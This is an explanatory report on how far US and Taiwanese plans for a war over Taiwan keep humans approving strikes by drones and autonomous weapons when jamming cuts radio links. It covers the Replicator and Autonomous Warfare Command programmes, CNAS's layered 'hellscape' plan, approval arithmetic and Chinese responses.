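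## Human control in plans for a war over Taiwan

American planners have discussed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more publicly than any other major war, and some of their plans depend on large numbers of unmanned weapons. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 170 kilometres wide, where both sides would jam radio links. Much of the planning is secret, but the public part shows how far officers and analysts expect humans to stay in control when those links fail.

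### The hellscape and the drones to fill it

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to "turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape". As soon as a Chinese invasion fleet began to move, the US military would send in thousands of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. He wanted to make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" while other forces got into position (Taipei Times, 2024). Paparo said some of the capabilities were classified, so outsiders cannot tell who would approve the attacks.

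In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the revised directive on autonomous weapons that January, announced the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, a programme to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. The first weapons the Pentagon named for it still relied on people to choose targets. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that operators program a target into one of them, the Switchblade 600, and can call off the attack only while their link to it works.

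The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025. It began with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for fiscal year 2027. Most of today's drones still depend on a link to an operator, so buying more of them would not be enough. Researchers at CSIS want the group to develop software that can coordinate thousands of drones and eventually choose targets for them.

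### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress that he would soon create a command for autonomous warfare within an existing one. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a separate command under a four-star officer in its draft defence bill, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

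Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach an initial working state by 1 October. Vincent adds that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress.

Congress may not support the Pentagon's planned autonomous command, AUTOWARCOM. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, has signalled trouble for the plan, and its support in the annual defence bill looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The money is also uncertain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that it was to come from a reconciliation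 bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In November Rogers ruled out the $350 billion defence version of that bill but thought one with about $100 billion might pass, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. By early December even that looked unlikely. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

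The memo makes the command responsible for building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces. It does not change who may approve an attack, so the Pentagon's directive would still apply. But the way the Pentagon buys drones could affect human control indirectly. In October, according to MeriTalk, the officials setting up the command wrote that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. If the judges mainly count hits, a drone that turns back whenever it loses its link to its operator will score badly.

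The command would also give autonomous weapons a senior advocate inside the Pentagon. A headquarters created for autonomous warfare might resist limits on it, as Bomber Command resisted limits on city bombing.

### What planners expect of the radio link

The most detailed public version of the hellscape is a plan for Taiwan's own forces. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) argue in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. American forces not stationed on the island would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer. The plan has four layers and is designed to work even if China jams communications and satellite navigation across the strait.

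| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | Who or what picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range drones, drone boats, undersea drones, cruise missiles | The weapon's own sensors, which look for any ship |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, medium-range drones | Mines react to passing ships, and drones hunt the ships that mines have slowed |
| Last 5 km | Short-range drones, rockets, missiles | An operator, by sight; some drones can hold the target if the link fails |
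| Beaches | Small drones, antitank missiles, mines | Mostly operators, some of them through a cable |

In the outer layer, Taiwan would need to know only roughly where the fleet was and where it was heading. High-altitude drones, balloons, or small undersea drones that send short bursts of data could supply that information. Identifying the most valuable ships would require live tracking and long-range communications, and Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan not to count on either. They therefore accept "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan".

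The word recalls the submarine campaigns of the world wars, but Pettyjohn and Campbell have a better legal case than Germany had when it sank neutral ships, because most ships in an invasion fleet would be warships or carrying troops. The American directive does not bind Taiwan's forces, but American units that joined the fight would have to follow it.

Some undersea drones would have no communications link even without jamming. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), which draws on a two-day war game, considers drones with a range of over 1,000 kilometres that would stay silent under water to avoid detection. If such a drone carried weapons, a person could make decisions about its targets only before it submerged.

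The Belfer Center expects the US president's decision on fully autonomous weapons to depend on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan. It thinks China would probably start with a blockade, enforced largely by its coast guard. American leaders would be unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons in a blockade, because one mistaken attack could start a larger war and crewed or remotely piloted forces could do the same jobs. In an invasion, the centre sees fully autonomous weapons as necessary, because it expects China to cut the communication links people need to control weapons.

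The centre also estimated in February 2025 that such weapons were at least five years away, but it had in mind weapons that understand a changing battle and interpret what people in it intend. A drone boat that rams any ship within a set area needs far less capability. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that undersea drones could attack by counting passing ships or matching their magnetic or acoustic signatures, as some mines do.

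War games have strengthened the case for autonomy. TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that swarms of cheap, highly autonomous drones were decisive in simulations by the US Air Force and independent organisations. The drones in those games were networked with one another, but this does not mean they had a link to an operator on shore. *How underwater drones could shape a potential Taiwan-China conflict* (O'Donnell, 2024) reports that a CNAS exercise in 2024 also pointed to more autonomy and to underwater drones. These results depend on the designers' assumptions about jamming and software errors, so they show that autonomy would be useful but not how often autonomous weapons would hit the wrong ship.

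### Approving 1,000 weapons in an hour

A simple calculation suggests that the number of weapons would not be the main obstacle to human approval in such a war. Suppose 1,000 weapons reach the fleet within an hour, and an officer needs 30 seconds to look at each weapon's picture and approve or refuse the attack. Reviewing them all would take about 8.3 hours of work, so nine officers could do it within the hour if the weapons arrived at a steady rate. The figure of 1,000 is realistic, since FlightGlobal reports that by mid-2024 the United States had cleared the sale of 1,011 small attack drones to Taiwan.

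1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours of work

If every link worked, nine officers could approve 1,000 weapons within an hour at 30 seconds each. Thirty seconds is a short time for each decision, but 34 officers would be enough even at two minutes. If all the weapons arrived within ten minutes, 50 officers could approve them at 30 seconds each. These are small numbers for an armed force. An army can let drones fly and search by themselves, which removes the need for most of the staff that piloted drones require, and still have officers approve the weapons.

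The numbers look quite different when links fail.

| Share of weapons with a working link | Officers needed at 30 seconds each | Weapons that nobody can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0 |
| 70% | 6 | 300 |
| 40% | 4 | 600 |
| 10% | 1 | 900 |

If only 40 per cent of the weapons keep a link, the other 600 must either abort or strike without approval. Recruiting more officers would not change that figure. Fewer officers are needed as jamming gets worse, because there are fewer pictures to look at. Better radios, relay aircraft or weapons that can be steered by cable would do more for human control than a larger staff.

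Real jamming would also be more uneven than the table suggests. Chinese warships and aircraft would carry jammers, so weapons would tend to lose their links as they approached the fleet, which is when an officer would need to see their pictures. Approving each target would be more manageable close to shore. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect landing craft to approach a beach in waves of about 20 and to take about ten minutes over the last five kilometres. One officer approving a target every 30 seconds could just keep up with a wave.

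### Keeping a person involved without a link

A commander can make some decisions before the link fails. Four methods are available, and each has a military cost.

An officer can approve a particular ship as the target before launch, and the weapon then flies to where the ship should be. This works well for fast missiles. A cruise missile flying at 850 kilometres an hour takes less than 11 minutes to travel 150 kilometres, and a ship sailing at 28 kilometres an hour would move only about 5 kilometres in that time. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take an hour to cover the same distance. By then the ship could be anywhere in an area of nearly 2,500 square kilometres, and the drone might find a different ship.

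Commanders could keep some control by limiting where and when a weapon can attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest drone boats that follow planned routes and attack only within set zones. The commander would be deciding to treat any ship there during the attack as an enemy. Fishing boats and neutral merchant ships would need a warning, which would also reveal the zone's location to China. Taiwan and the United States would have to keep their own ships out, including those bringing supplies.

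Allowing autonomous weapons to attack only ships would prevent some of the worst mistakes, because software can recognise a large hull at sea more easily than it can tell a soldier from a civilian. But this limit would rule out using the same weapons against troops ashore. If it also barred attacks on small vessels, to protect fishermen, it would spare many of the landing craft that carry the troops.

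**Abort when the link fails.** Of the four, only this rule always preserves approval of each attack at the time it happens. If 40 per cent of weapons keep their links, a commander who wants 1,000 approved attacks has to send 2,500 weapons. Taiwan's industry can make only about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. The rule would also reward China for jamming, since every broken link would take a weapon out of the attack.

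A rule requiring a person to approve each target would permit automatic abort. It would also permit approval before launch if the weapon could reliably find the chosen ship. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" would probably allow all four methods. Limits on the area and type of target preserve some human judgment but leave the final choice between ships to the weapon.

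### Chinese plans

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect software to play a larger part in war. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studies Chinese military writing, reported that some PLA thinkers anticipated a battlefield "singularity", when people could no longer keep up with machines. These writings show what officers and researchers think future war will require, but they are not orders about who may approve an attack.

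*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study by the American research organisation CNA, concludes that the PLA is developing its own autonomous drone swarms. China could launch them from land, ships or aircraft to attack enemy ships, and American and allied forces defending Taiwan could face them in the strait. PLA researchers also read American defence publications to find weaknesses in American drones. According to Wang, Chinese observers told the South China Morning Post in 2024 that the PLA could answer the hellscape with larger swarms and more advanced AI.

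Chinese officials have publicly mocked the American plan, and a defence ministry spokesman said that its advocates should prepare to "burn in hell". But *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, finds that many Chinese military experts take the idea seriously. They propose putting lasers on ships, improving electronic warfare and attacking American supply lines. According to the Belfer Center, Chinese doctrine also calls for attacking command networks and jamming satellite navigation. If China followed this advice and doctrine, it would be attacking the links that let Americans approve their drones' targets.

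The narrow ban that China favours would hardly restrict these swarms. But China may find it easier than the United States to keep people involved, because it would be fighting near its own coast and, if it controlled the air, could keep relay aircraft up to connect drones to their operators. The side with weaker communication links would gain more from dropping human approval, which makes it harder for the two to hold each other to the same limit.

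Pettyjohn and Campbell describe the PLA's command structure as centralised. This could make its leaders either more or less willing to let software control weapons. Leaders who are reluctant to let junior officers decide might also distrust software, or they might prefer it because headquarters could write its rules in advance.

Chinese drone swarms would also push American forces towards automatic defences. Pettyjohn and Campbell (CNAS, 2025), summarising research that included a US-China war game, warn that American forces are not ready for such attacks. Crews could use supervised defences against drones without an urgent-need waiver.

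### A crowded strait and large targets

One view is that the strait would be too crowded for people to keep choosing targets. Warships, ferries, landing craft and the boats of China's maritime militia would be moving at once, some carrying reflectors and false heat sources to confuse incoming weapons. Chinese missiles might already have destroyed the headquarters responsible for approving attacks. On this view, commanders would have to let weapons choose their own targets or accept that many would not attack.

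However, the largest ships are unusually easy targets to approve early. The Belfer Center counts 153 major surface warships in the Chinese navy. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take one officer about 25 hours, so a small team could finish in a day. The centre assumes that the United States would have enough warning of an invasion. Early approval of a warship also stays valid for longer than early approval of a tank, because a destroyer remains a lawful target wherever it sails during the war and few civilians are likely to be near it.

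The second argument is convincing for warships but weaker for the ships that carry troops. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land about 19,000 soldiers in one trip, so an invasion would also need civilian vessels. China had at least 63 suitable ferries by 2019. Whether a ferry is a lawful target depends on how China is using it, which a drone's camera may not show. An officer with good intelligence could approve ferries as they loaded troops, but a cheap drone might not recognise the same ferry at sea.

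Better missiles could preserve more human control than cheap drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles could damage about ten ships, and that the drones alone would hit only two or three. A commander could therefore send the drones unarmed, to draw defensive fire, and aim the missiles at ships an officer had approved minutes earlier. By those estimates, the raid would still damage about seven ships, at least until Chinese crews learned to ignore the drones. But Taiwan has few such missiles. After using them, it would have to rely mostly on armed drones to attack ships far from shore.
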